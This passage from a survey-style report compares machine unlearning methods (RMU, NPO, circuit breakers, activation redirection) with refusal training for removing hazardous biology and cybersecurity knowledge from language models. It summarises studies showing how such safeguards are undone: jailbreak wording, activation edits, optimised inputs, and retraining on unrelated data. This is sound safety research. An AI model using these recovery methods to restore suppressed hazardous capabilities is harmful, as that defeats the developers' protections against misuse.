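Negative preference optimization (NPO) is closer to DPO. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it by treating each text in the forget set as a rejected reply and leaving out the preferred one:

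loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)))

Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces gradient ascent, which lowers the log-probability of hazardous text with a constant gradient and can wreck the model. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to the lower bound on its loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the log-probability is 2σ(β · log(π/π_ref)), which starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it drops to 0.24 when the log-probability has fallen by 20, and to 0.005 when it has fallen by 60.

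NPO therefore aims at unlearning while scoring only outputs, and it inherits DPO's ambiguity about whether the facts survive.

### A low score with every parameter unchanged

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, reached a low WMDP score without any training. They sort the forget set into clusters by topic and record the model's average activation for each. When a user sends a request, a small separate program compares it with the clusters. If it resembles none of them, the model runs normally. If it resembles one or more, the software turns the activations at one layer away from the recorded averages without changing their length:

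*h*_new = (*h* − α*v*) · ‖*h*‖/‖*h* − α*v*‖

Here *v* is the direction to avoid, after removing whatever it shares with the retain set, and α now sets how far to turn *h*. If *h* = (3, 4) and α*v* = (0, 1), subtracting gives (3, 3), and restoring the original length of 5 gives about (3.5, 3.5).

On Zephyr-7B, Turani and colleagues' method cut the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. For RMU, they report 28.20% and 57.50% on the same tests. Their method changes no parameters, so all the knowledge must still be in the model. They acknowledge that anyone who has the parameters, or who removes the stored vectors, can recover the original model. A model can therefore have a near-random WMDP score and an almost unchanged MMLU score, the usual sign of successful unlearning, without having lost any knowledge.

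Turani and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their method from refusal, and they ran a good experiment to show why. They used TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. They kept the program that recognises forbidden topics but, instead of turning the activations, added an instruction to refuse. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, the refusing version scored 0.13 and the activation method 0.68. The score depends on the probability the model gives the true answer, which an instruction to refuse barely changes but turning the activations lowers.

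The activation method does more than withhold an answer. While it operates, the model's predictions resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. But this change in behaviour depends on the program recognising the topic. The program caught 86% of the forget questions in plain form and 74% when Turani and colleagues wrapped them in common jailbreak wording. The unmodified model handled the rest.

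The method is also hard to classify under a definition based on objectives, because it has no objective. It counts as representation-level because it acts directly on activations, but that label doesn't imply that the model's parameters have changed.

### The classifier in front of the capability

RMU does change the parameters, but it may work in a similar way. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note on LessWrong, compared Zephyr's activations before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the activations diverged sharply at the layer RMU targeted and became much larger there. The note concludes that the modified model roughly adds a large "junk" vector to its activations in hazardous contexts and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The later layers can't process the result properly, so the model writes gibberish.

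In the discussion below the note, one of the researchers proposed a simple way to distinguish refusal from methods like RMU and circuit breakers. Refusal is like a classifier in front of the model. The model refuses prompts that are classified as harmful, but a jailbreak can change the classification, and the capability is still intact. Unlearning and circuit breaking target the capability itself, so the model should be unable to produce the harmful content even if someone gets past the refusal.

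RMU is an awkward example for this argument because a model that adds noise only in hazardous contexts must detect those contexts. It too has something like a classifier, which controls when noise is added to an ability that otherwise still works. One of RMU's creators replied in the same discussion that they were no longer sure whether to call it unlearning or robust refusal, and that "circuit breaking" might be a better name.

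An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports the objection. Using the same data as for circuit breakers, they trained a small network to read a model's activations at every token of a reply and stop the reply if it detected harm. This doesn't change the model, so it can't damage its knowledge. On Llama 3, the detector reduced the average attack success rate across five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%, with the same rate of over-refusal. Detection alone therefore provided most of the benefit, although the attackers did not know about the detector or try to fool it.

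RMU and circuit breakers still differ from refusal training, which mostly affects the opening of a reply, because their detectors can respond at any token, including those of the answer itself. Disguising an answer is harder than disguising a request, because an answer that no longer contains the hazardous material is useless to the attacker. This explains why circuit breakers worked so well when an answer had already begun. The difference matters much less when an attacker has the model's parameters and can try to disable the detector or cancel its effect.

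RMU may also do damage beyond the added noise, since cancelling that noise restored only part of the lost WMDP score. The note suggests that RMU turns neurons that once helped with hazardous topics into sources of noise, which would destroy their old contribution. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

RMU also treats all forget-set text the same way, regardless of which features the text activates. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU on these grounds and proposes a more selective successor, which should spare more legitimate knowledge.

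### Combining erasure and refusal

An RMU model that answers a dangerous question with gibberish is unpleasant to use and advertises that someone has tampered with it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to remove the knowledge and then have the system refuse politely when someone asks for it. They rely on a quantity called free energy, computed from the scores *z* that the model gives to every possible next token. In its simplest form it is

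*E* = −log Σ exp(*z*)

With three tokens and scores of (5, 1, 0), the energy is −5.02. With equal scores of (1, 1, 1), it is −2.10. Yang and colleagues treat low energy as a sign that the model has an answer and high energy as a sign that it is choosing words more or less at random. Training pushes the energy above one limit on the forget set and below another on the retain set. Both limits come from the original model's scores. If a reply's energy exceeds a threshold when someone later uses the model, the software replaces the reply with a refusal.

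Free energy depends on the overall level of the model's scores as well as on how uniform its predictions are, so a plain-language summary of *Distinguishable Deletion* isn't quite right to call it a measure of uniformity. Subtracting 3 from each score in the first example gives (2, −2, −3), which raises the energy to −2.02 but leaves every probability the same. In principle, training could raise the energy above the limit by lowering all the scores together, without the model forgetting anything. The low WMDP results suggest that more than this happened, but energy alone can't establish that the knowledge is gone.

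Yang and colleagues describe their method as acting on latent representations. By the definition used here, its objective is output-level, because it depends only on the final scores. They compared it with several others on Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Objective acts on | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 64.6% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| gradient ascent with a retain loss | outputs | 27.4% | 26.6% | 44.4% |
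| NPO | outputs | 26.5% | 30.7% | 50.1% |
| RMU | activations | 25.6% | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Distinguishable Deletion | outputs | 25.7% | 27.4% | 52.6% |

All four methods brought the biology score close to chance, regardless of what their objective acted on. Distinguishable Deletion preserved the most general knowledge, but its lead over NPO is about as large as the reported uncertainty. RMU lowered the MMLU score by nine points here, compared with one point in Li and colleagues' own test on the same model, which again suggests that tuning matters a lot.

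The polite refusals worked well on TOFU, where the energy threshold identified every question about the forgotten authors, even with jailbreaks. Anyone running an open-weight copy could omit this check, though, leaving only the erasure. Yang and colleagues report that the method also resisted relearning on TOFU. But those models had learned about the invented authors in a brief round of fine-tuning, and knowledge absorbed throughout pretraining may be harder to remove.

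*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) also found that the type of objective mattered less than one might expect. Kale and Harris paired 2,583 harmful uses of 68 dual-use concepts with harmless uses of the same concepts, taught both to four models, and then tried to remove the harmful half with RMU and three output-level methods. They scored each model by subtracting its remaining harmfulness on the harmful questions from its remaining helpfulness on the harmless ones. The results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method, and all four methods fell well short of a model that had learned only the harmless half.

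### Models with these methods built in

Li and colleagues released their RMU models publicly on Hugging Face. The clearest example of a company building a model with circuit breakers is Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Gray Swan AI, where several of the method's inventors worked. Zou and colleagues report that Cygnet complied with harmful requests an average of 0.8% of the time across ten tests, and that its MT-Bench score rose from 8.05 to 8.21. Cygnet also uses other controls on activations, so these results don't isolate the effect of circuit breakers. Both examples started from open models, and neither is evidence of what the largest developers do inside their commercial models.

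## Whether degraded knowledge is gone or hidden

RMU, ELM and NPO can all bring a model's WMDP score close to chance, but so can software that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. To find out whether a model has lost its hazardous knowledge, researchers need a definition of lost knowledge that doesn't depend on how the model answers questions, and tests that could show when a model doesn't meet that definition.

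### What it would mean for knowledge to be gone

Under the usual ideal, knowledge is gone if the unlearned model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. Retraining a modern language model for this comparison is computationally infeasible, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Models whose developers filtered the pretraining text come closest to such a retrained model.

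Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that applies to a single fact. Did the World Health Organization begin in 1948 or 1949? The answer is 1948. Now imagine a world where the answer is 1949, in which developers train a model and then apply the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, the final parameters in the two worlds shouldn't differ in any predictable way. Formally,

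I(U(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, θ is the trained model's parameters, U is the unlearning process and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose both years are equally likely, and the parameters always allow a guess that is right with probability *p*. The mutual information in bits is then

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 if *p* is 0.5, about 0.53 if *p* is 0.9, and 1 if the parameters settle the matter completely.

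The definition is hard to apply because *p* refers to the best possible way of extracting the fact, and nobody can try every way. It also suits isolated facts better than skills. A model that has lost a fact might still guess it from related knowledge, and the ability to write code can't be broken down into independent facts. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the definition may be stricter than safety requires, since a fact that nobody can extract in practice does no harm.

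### Reading the layers and retraining the model

Researchers can look for surviving knowledge in a model's activations as it runs. The logit lens, a simpler relative of the tuned lens, applies the model's own final scoring step to the activations of an earlier layer. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question scores highest at a middle layer but not at the last one, the model still has the knowledge and a later part of the model suppresses it.

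*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for the same input, activations before and after unlearning stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. It concludes that the model's encoding of the sensitive knowledge was largely intact. That is a reasonable guess, but small differences in activations can matter a lot. A method such as RMU, which adds noise at an early layer, should also produce a different pattern.

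Failing to find a fact with the logit lens or a linear probe is much less informative than finding it, because these methods examine activations, while facts are stored in parameters. If unlearning scrambles an early layer, the later layers that hold a fact may never receive the input needed to retrieve it. Deeb and Roger make this point about RMU, which leaves knowledge in the model that probes miss but other methods can recover.

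Further training can reveal knowledge that cannot be detected in any layer. The simplest way to test for it is to retrain the model on the forget set and measure how quickly its score recovers. However, a model that never had the knowledge would also learn from the forget set, and Deeb and Roger observe that there is no obvious baseline for what counts as quick. *DETER* (2026) uses one possible measure, the number of tokens of medical text a model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as a model trained without any suppression.

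A cleaner solution is to train the model on data that could not have taught it the missing knowledge. Any knowledge that then returns must have been there already. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where they count unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the parameters or by training on data that shares little or no information with the target knowledge.

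### DPO and unlearning on the same model

Łucki and colleagues made the most direct comparison between refusal training and unlearning. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, one they trained with NPO, and one they trained with DPO to refuse questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They restricted the DPO training to these subjects so that it would compete with unlearning on equal terms. The main results for biology were:

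| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, normal use | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| WMDP biology, best intermediate layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| WMDP biology, after slight unrelated training | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| MMLU, normal use | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

In normal use, all three methods look like successful unlearning, and DPO has the lowest hazard score. Epifantsev and colleagues, by contrast, found that models pick the right letter even for questions they would refuse. The training data probably explains the difference. In each DPO pair on a hazardous subject, the preferred reply was a refusal and the rejected reply was the correct answer, so training directly lowered the probability of correct answers. Ordinary chat models have not been trained this way on exam questions. Refusal training can therefore also produce a near-random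 WMDP score if its examples resemble the test closely enough.

DPO and RMU differ at the intermediate layers. Under DPO, the best layer still gave the right answer 48.2% of the time, or 56% according to a different passage of the same paper. Under RMU, the best layer reached 31.8%, not much better than chance. Reporting only the best layer slightly overstates how well the lens recovers answers, so RMU's 31.8% may reflect almost no remaining knowledge. On this evidence alone, RMU would seem to remove knowledge and DPO to hide it.

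Retraining reverses that ranking. Łucki and colleagues gave each model a very small amount of further training on texts from the retain set, which by design excludes the hazardous knowledge. RMU, which had the least knowledge detectable with the lens, regained about 92% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. MMLU scores changed by less than two points, so a general improvement in answering questions doesn't explain these gains. With more training of the same kind, all three recovered completely.

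RMU's noise explains both results. The noise overwhelms the activations from an early layer onwards, so the lens can't recover anything from them, but a single mechanism produces it, and undoing that mechanism exposes all the knowledge that the noise hid. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score to 64.7%, the level of the original, by changing its activations without changing its parameters. In the earlier research note on RMU, cancelling the noise had restored only part of the score, so RMU might also have destroyed some knowledge. The full recovery makes substantial destruction unlikely, at least for knowledge that WMDP can measure.

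This repair drew on the original model, so it might have put the answers back in. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tested a correction computed from the unlearned model alone. The correction raised WMDP accuracy from 31.0% to 48.9% for an RMU model and from 24.1% to 39.4% for an ELM model, with no loss on MMLU, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Some of the knowledge was therefore still in those models, although the test recovered only part of it, and the amount depended on the unlearning method.

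Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as safety training does, and they question whether it has any practical advantage. They make a partial exception for NPO, which resisted most of their tests better than the other two methods and showed what they call "signs of deep unlearning". General damage to the NPO model does not seem to explain why it recovered less, since it lost six points on MMLU, while the DPO model lost more than eight and still recovered further.

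### Using some facts to test for others

The retain set may be somewhat related to the hazard, since general biology texts could help a model answer questions about dangerous biology. Deeb and Roger designed a test that handles this more carefully. They make a model unlearn a list of independent facts, retrain it on most of them, and then ask it about the rest.

Suppose the list consists of twentieth-century events and their dates, including the founding of the World Health Organization and the first ascent of Everest. After unlearning, the model can give neither date. A researcher then trains it on hundreds of the dates, including the first but not the second, which can't be inferred from the others. If the model can now say that Everest was climbed in 1953, it must have known the date all along, and the training only restored its tendency to use what it knew. A model that had lost the dates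 would learn the ones it was shown and keep guessing at the rest.

Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the final questions. They used three collections of knowledge from pretraining: dates of events, MMLU subjects grouped so as to have little in common, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. They compared RMU with two output-level methods. Gradient difference lowers the probability of the forget set while raising that of the retain set, and the other method trains the model on wrong answers. For each one they computed

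recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three collections, in tests where unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, though the rate slightly overstates how much, because guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about four fifths of the original's lead over chance.

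Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought most of the forgotten dates back. The need to preserve the rest of the model was therefore not the only reason the methods failed. A model can seem to have lost nearly all its knowledge and still have the facts its developer wanted to remove.

To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model in which they knew the knowledge was hidden. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. The test might still miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering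 one fact would not help uncover the others.

The most surprising result came from another experiment with invented birthdays, which the model had also learned from fine-tuning. RMU again failed to remove them, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate of 35% is about what we would expect from a model that had never learned them. By this test, the two output-level methods had removed the facts.

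Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. They tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, and it is unclear whether the invented content or the late training made the difference. Either way, success on TOFU should count for less, because models also learn its facts about invented authors through fine-tuning. Models learn hazardous biology during pretraining, and every method in these experiments failed to remove knowledge learned at that stage.

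### When safety training came off worse

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, judged unlearning more favourably. They took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them, using either safety training (DPO or a method that teaches the model to answer that it doesn't know) or unlearning (gradient ascent or NPO). They then retrained each resulting model on similarly worded questions about other authors and counted how often it named the forgotten authors.

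The safety-trained models had stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned models, but they recovered almost all of them within a few training steps. The unlearned models recovered some too, but consistently fewer. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training only makes a model appear to forget and is much more vulnerable than unlearning, whereas Łucki and colleagues had found little difference between the two.

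The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Only DPO and NPO were tested in both, and in both, models recovered more knowledge after DPO than after NPO. Łucki and colleagues are pessimistic about unlearning largely because of RMU, after which models recovered the most knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues did not test RMU. So a developer shouldn't expect a method to be harder to undo than refusal training just because it is called unlearning.

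The facts also differed in origin. Yoon and colleagues' model learned about TOFU's fictional authors in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference, a close relative of gradient ascent, could remove facts learned in fine-tuning but not those learned in pretraining. Gradient ascent's advantage on TOFU may therefore shrink or disappear for hazardous knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' results suggest that NPO keeps some of its advantage for such knowledge, but those results come from a single model.

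Yoon and colleagues also propose a reason why harmless training brings knowledge back. An answer in TOFU consists mostly of stock phrasing, such as "the full name of the author is", followed by the name itself. They found that unlearning lowered the probability of the phrasing more than that of the name. When given the stock phrasing, the unlearned model still supplied the right name about 90% of the time. Retraining on similar sentences about other people restores the phrasing, and the model can then supply the name.

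This resembles one outcome that the DPO loss allows, in which training makes an answer unlikely but does little to lower the probability of the few tokens that carry the fact.

### How much of the recovered knowledge is usable

Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions. A 2026 project also examined the text written by six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It first confirmed that scores can recover after training unrelated to biology. Training an RMU version on school mathematics problems raised its WMDP biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell by about three points. The mathematics problems can't have taught the model any virology, so the recovery is hard to explain unless the knowledge had survived unlearning.

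The models did less well at explaining their answers. The project altered the activations of two RMU-type models so that they picked the right letter for questions they had previously got wrong, then examined the explanations given with a sample of these answers. The explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. In most of the rest, it contradicted the answer or was incoherent, and sometimes the right letter appeared without any support.

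The fair comparison is with questions that the same models had answered correctly throughout, and the explanations for those were sound only 60% to 63% of the time. Much of the confusion was therefore lasting damage from unlearning and had little to do with how the answers were recovered. The samples were small, and the grader knew which group each answer came from in at least part of the work, but the results suggest that multiple-choice scores exaggerate how much useful help returns. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that inputs from an automated search could easily get the RMU model to converse about WMDP questions again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The inputs that restored the most accuracy didn't necessarily restore its ability to converse.

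The same project also tested whether unlearning is just a form of refusal. In the one version where it could isolate a clean refusal direction, suppressing that direction cut refusals from 98% to zero but did not change the WMDP score. In that model, at least, unlearning hid the knowledge by some means other than refusal.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that a test may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy improved on questions about the other authors, whom it could not have known. Apparently the biographies share patterns that help a model guess. Anyone running the same experiment on an unlearned model would have mistaken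 the improvement for recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues extend the argument to inputs that an automated search has optimised to bring knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues had found such inputs, which raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9%. Specifying the answer to a four-choice question takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. The optimised text could hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could have contained the answers. To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues optimised an input on a small Llama model that had memorised the test. The same input raised the score of the ordinary version, which had not memorised the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

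A text's capacity is only an upper limit on what it contains, though. The search in Łucki and colleagues' experiment used six questions, and it seems unlikely to have encoded the answers to a thousand others in the text. Feng and colleagues' demonstration, by contrast, gave the search access to a model that had memorized all the answers. Their objection is a reason to doubt this kind of test, but the recoveries after training on mathematics or on unrelated dates don't depend on it.

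Their claim about formats is better supported. With the optimised input, the RMU model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. Fine-tuning restored accuracy when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly after NPO. Another of their measures ranked the methods differently, and on that measure NPO appeared to make a model more likely to generate forgotten answers than it was before unlearning.

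This criticism applies to Deeb and Roger, who retrained and tested their models with multiple-choice questions. Their results show that the parameters still contain enough information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which rules out removal in the strict sense, but they don't show that an attacker could get a clear written explanation. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could introduce, and that they test several formats, including those real users would encounter.

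### Methods built to resist relearning

Because their diagnosis is that unlearning suppresses stock phrasing, Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the forget set in many ways, so that the examples have only the facts in common. After unlearning with varied wording, the model no longer supplied the invented authors' names, even when the stock phrasing was present. It also kept more of its other knowledge because it needed fewer training steps to forget. Since the authors were invented, Deeb and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts applies here too.

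Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, locate the weakness in the geometry of activations. When a model reads the forget set, its activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the model along the few dominant directions. Many different texts share these, so almost any related training pushes the model back along them. Under a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change along direction *k* that relearning undoes is about

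1 − exp(−*c* · σ*ₖ*² · *T*)

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance of the activations along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. If *c* · σ*ₖ*² is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one, five steps undo 99% of the change along the first and 5% along the second.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, so the pressure to change falls on the minor ones. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a relative of circuit breakers that turns the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original directions. They also combined it with an earlier technique called CIR, which removes dominant directions from the training gradients. The relearning test was Deeb and Roger's, and the model was Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results for WMDP biology:

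| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

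In the last row, the model still scored close to chance on hazardous biology after relearning, and it had lost less than one point on MMLU. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which cut the score after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7% when added to MLP Breaking. MCU alone changed the score by about one point, and adding it to CIR changed it by about three. MCU contributed more in cybersecurity, where it lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Because CIR also works by avoiding the dominant directions, its success supports the general explanation even where MCU adds little.

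These results are the best evidence so far that a developer can suppress knowledge from pretraining so that the suppression survives the relearning test, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues' formula describes how slowly relearning undoes a change, and in the example above, 500 steps would also undo 99% of the change along the minor direction. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the relevant training signals largely cancel out along minor directions, so even unlimited relearning might not rebuild what was there. They did not test the models against jailbreaks.

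A test also loses some of its value once people design methods to pass it. Deeb and Roger tried their test on RepNoise, an earlier method intended to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching more widely for suitable training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as from the original model. Nobody can tell in advance how wide such a search needs to be.

Making a model resist relearning can also lower its general performance. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, compared several methods on Zephyr-7B after tuning each to bring the average WMDP score close to chance. One designed specifically to resist relearning reduced the model's MMLU score from 0.581 to 0.414. Sharp Min–Max, which also aims for unlearning that withstands small parameter changes, scored 0.535, and SAUL scored 0.542.

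SAUL preserves general knowledge by stopping when the model has forgotten enough. The developer sets a target α for the loss on the forget set, and after each step the method updates the weight λ that it gives to forgetting:

new λ = max(0, λ + μ(α − forget loss))

Suppose the target forget loss α is 3, the step size μ is 0.5 and the weight on forgetting λ is 0.2. If the forget loss is 2, λ rises to 0.7 and training pushes harder to forget. If the loss is 4, λ drops to zero and training only protects the retain set. Most other methods keep raising the forget loss after it reaches the target, which does needless damage.

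However, a low score on the forget set is a questionable stopping point if a model can score low and still retain the knowledge. Choi and colleagues offer no guarantee against relearning. Their WMDP comparison doesn't include a relearning test, so it can't show whether the method that lost 17 points on MMLU made the hazardous knowledge harder to recover in return.

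## What legitimate knowledge each approach costs

Unlearning papers usually report the legitimate knowledge lost as a change in the model's MMLU score. A drop of a point or two hardly matters to most users, but virologists and security engineers may lose far more because the hazardous knowledge is central to their fields. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, but the model may refuse to share it with people who have good reasons to ask.

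### The dual-use argument

The argument against removing knowledge from a model has two premises. Hazardous tasks draw on knowledge that legitimate work also requires, and removing knowledge removes it for every user. If both are true, legitimate users lose the same knowledge that attackers do.

Legitimate and harmful work rely on much of the same knowledge. Wybitul breaks work with a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running specialised equipment. Hospital laboratories and vaccine makers need most of the same skills. An attacker can exploit this overlap by splitting a clearly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions, any of which a virologist might ask.

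The hazard may lie in a small set of rare specifics that almost no legitimate user needs, rather than in the skills that attacks share with harmless work. If so, a developer could delete those specifics and leave the rest of the field intact. Chemistry offers some support for this, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular compounds and their precursors. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful applications may break down entirely into parts that harmless work also requires. Barez and colleagues add that a model which has lost one chemical synthesis might find another route to a harmful substance.

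Deleting only the specifics is also difficult in practice, because someone has to collect them in a forget set, which would itself be a dangerous document. Li and colleagues used scientific papers instead and targeted expert knowledge more broadly. Experiments of this kind therefore don't directly test narrower deletion, and they may overstate how much legitimate knowledge it would remove.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model may also harm people who never ask about anything hazardous. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones in new contexts. Presumably that includes the code it writes for ordinary customers.

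Removing knowledge from a single set of parameters removes it for every user. A company that hosts its models can get around this by keeping two versions and sending each user to the appropriate one. Wybitul considers this robust but impractical if every sensitive subject needs its own version. Wybitul proposes instead a single model that stores each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the company switches on only for authorised users. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose the knowledge inside it. Nobody has yet shown that this design works for dual-use knowledge. A developer that releases open weights can't use either approach, because it can't give different users different models.

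Even where both premises hold, they show only that legitimate users lose something when knowledge is removed, and how much they lose has to be measured. Removal takes the same knowledge from everyone, but some people depend on it more than others. A virologist with a library and experienced colleagues loses a convenience, while a novice attacker may lose the only available source of instruction.

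### Measuring the damage to neighbouring knowledge

The most detailed measurements come from Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied 12 unlearning methods to four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and divided the test questions into three parts. The forget part has the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The adjacent part has the MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security, which a model should still be able to answer. The generic part is the rest of MMLU.

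For each part they computed the relative loss of accuracy:

loss = 100 × (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU lowered average accuracy on the hazardous questions from 57.0% to 29.4%, a relative loss of 48.4%. On the adjacent questions, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 55.0%, a relative loss of 27.9%. The behavioural gap is the difference between these two losses, here 20.5 points. A large positive gap means that the method lowered accuracy much more on the hazardous questions than on the adjacent ones.

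Ataee and Triantafillou also looked inside the models. For a given collection of texts, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter:

*F*ᵢ = average over the texts of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one parameter and the loss is low when the model predicts the text well. They then compared the list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

internal change = 100% × ‖*F*_before − *F*_after‖ / ‖*F*_before‖

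If a model had only two parameters, and their sensitivities went from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5), the internal change would be 0.5/5, or 10%. The *adjacency gap* is the internal change on hazardous text minus the internal change on adjacent text. For RMU it is 7.05 − 6.04 = 1.01 points, so RMU changed the model only slightly more on hazardous text than on adjacent text.

The table gives both gaps for seven of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive-RMU is a version of RMU that adjusts the length of its target to the model's activations, and SimNPO is a version of NPO without a reference model. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.7% on the generic questions.

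| Method | Hazardous accuracy lost | Adjacent accuracy lost | Behavioural gap | Adjacency gap (internal) | Generic accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | +20.5 | +1.01 | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | +4.7 | −0.19 | 61.4% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | +13.0 | −6.18 | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 22.9% | +9.1 | −5.06 | 60.8% |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% | +2.7 | −10.22 | 64.1% |
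| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | −2.3 | −2.69 | 26.8% |
| Gradient difference | 55.1% | 59.0% | −3.9 | −1.88 | 24.0% |

Of the other five methods, three barely changed the model and two wrecked it, as gradient ascent and gradient difference did.

Generic accuracy would have been a poor guide to these losses. Adaptive-RMU lowered it by about four points but removed almost half the model's accuracy on adjacent questions. Relative figures like this one understate the loss a little, because guessing scores 25%. RMU removed about 86% of the model's advantage over guessing on hazardous questions and 41% on adjacent ones, while Adaptive-RMU removed 96% and 73%.

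However, the adjacent figures are rough. The accuracies behind them move in steps of 2.5 or 5 points, which suggests only about 20 questions per subject. Ataee and Triantafillou also report results on the complete tests, where RMU looks better. After RMU, the model answered 81 of 166 virology questions and 107 of 144 college biology questions correctly, compared with 88 and 111 after a method that hardly changed the model. In computer security it answered 58 of 100 correctly, compared with 82. Averaged in the same way, these results put RMU's adjacent loss at about 19%, most of it in computer security. After Adaptive-RMU, the model answered only 52 virology questions correctly, or 31%, so the choice between the two methods matters for virologists.

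### Why the two gaps disagree

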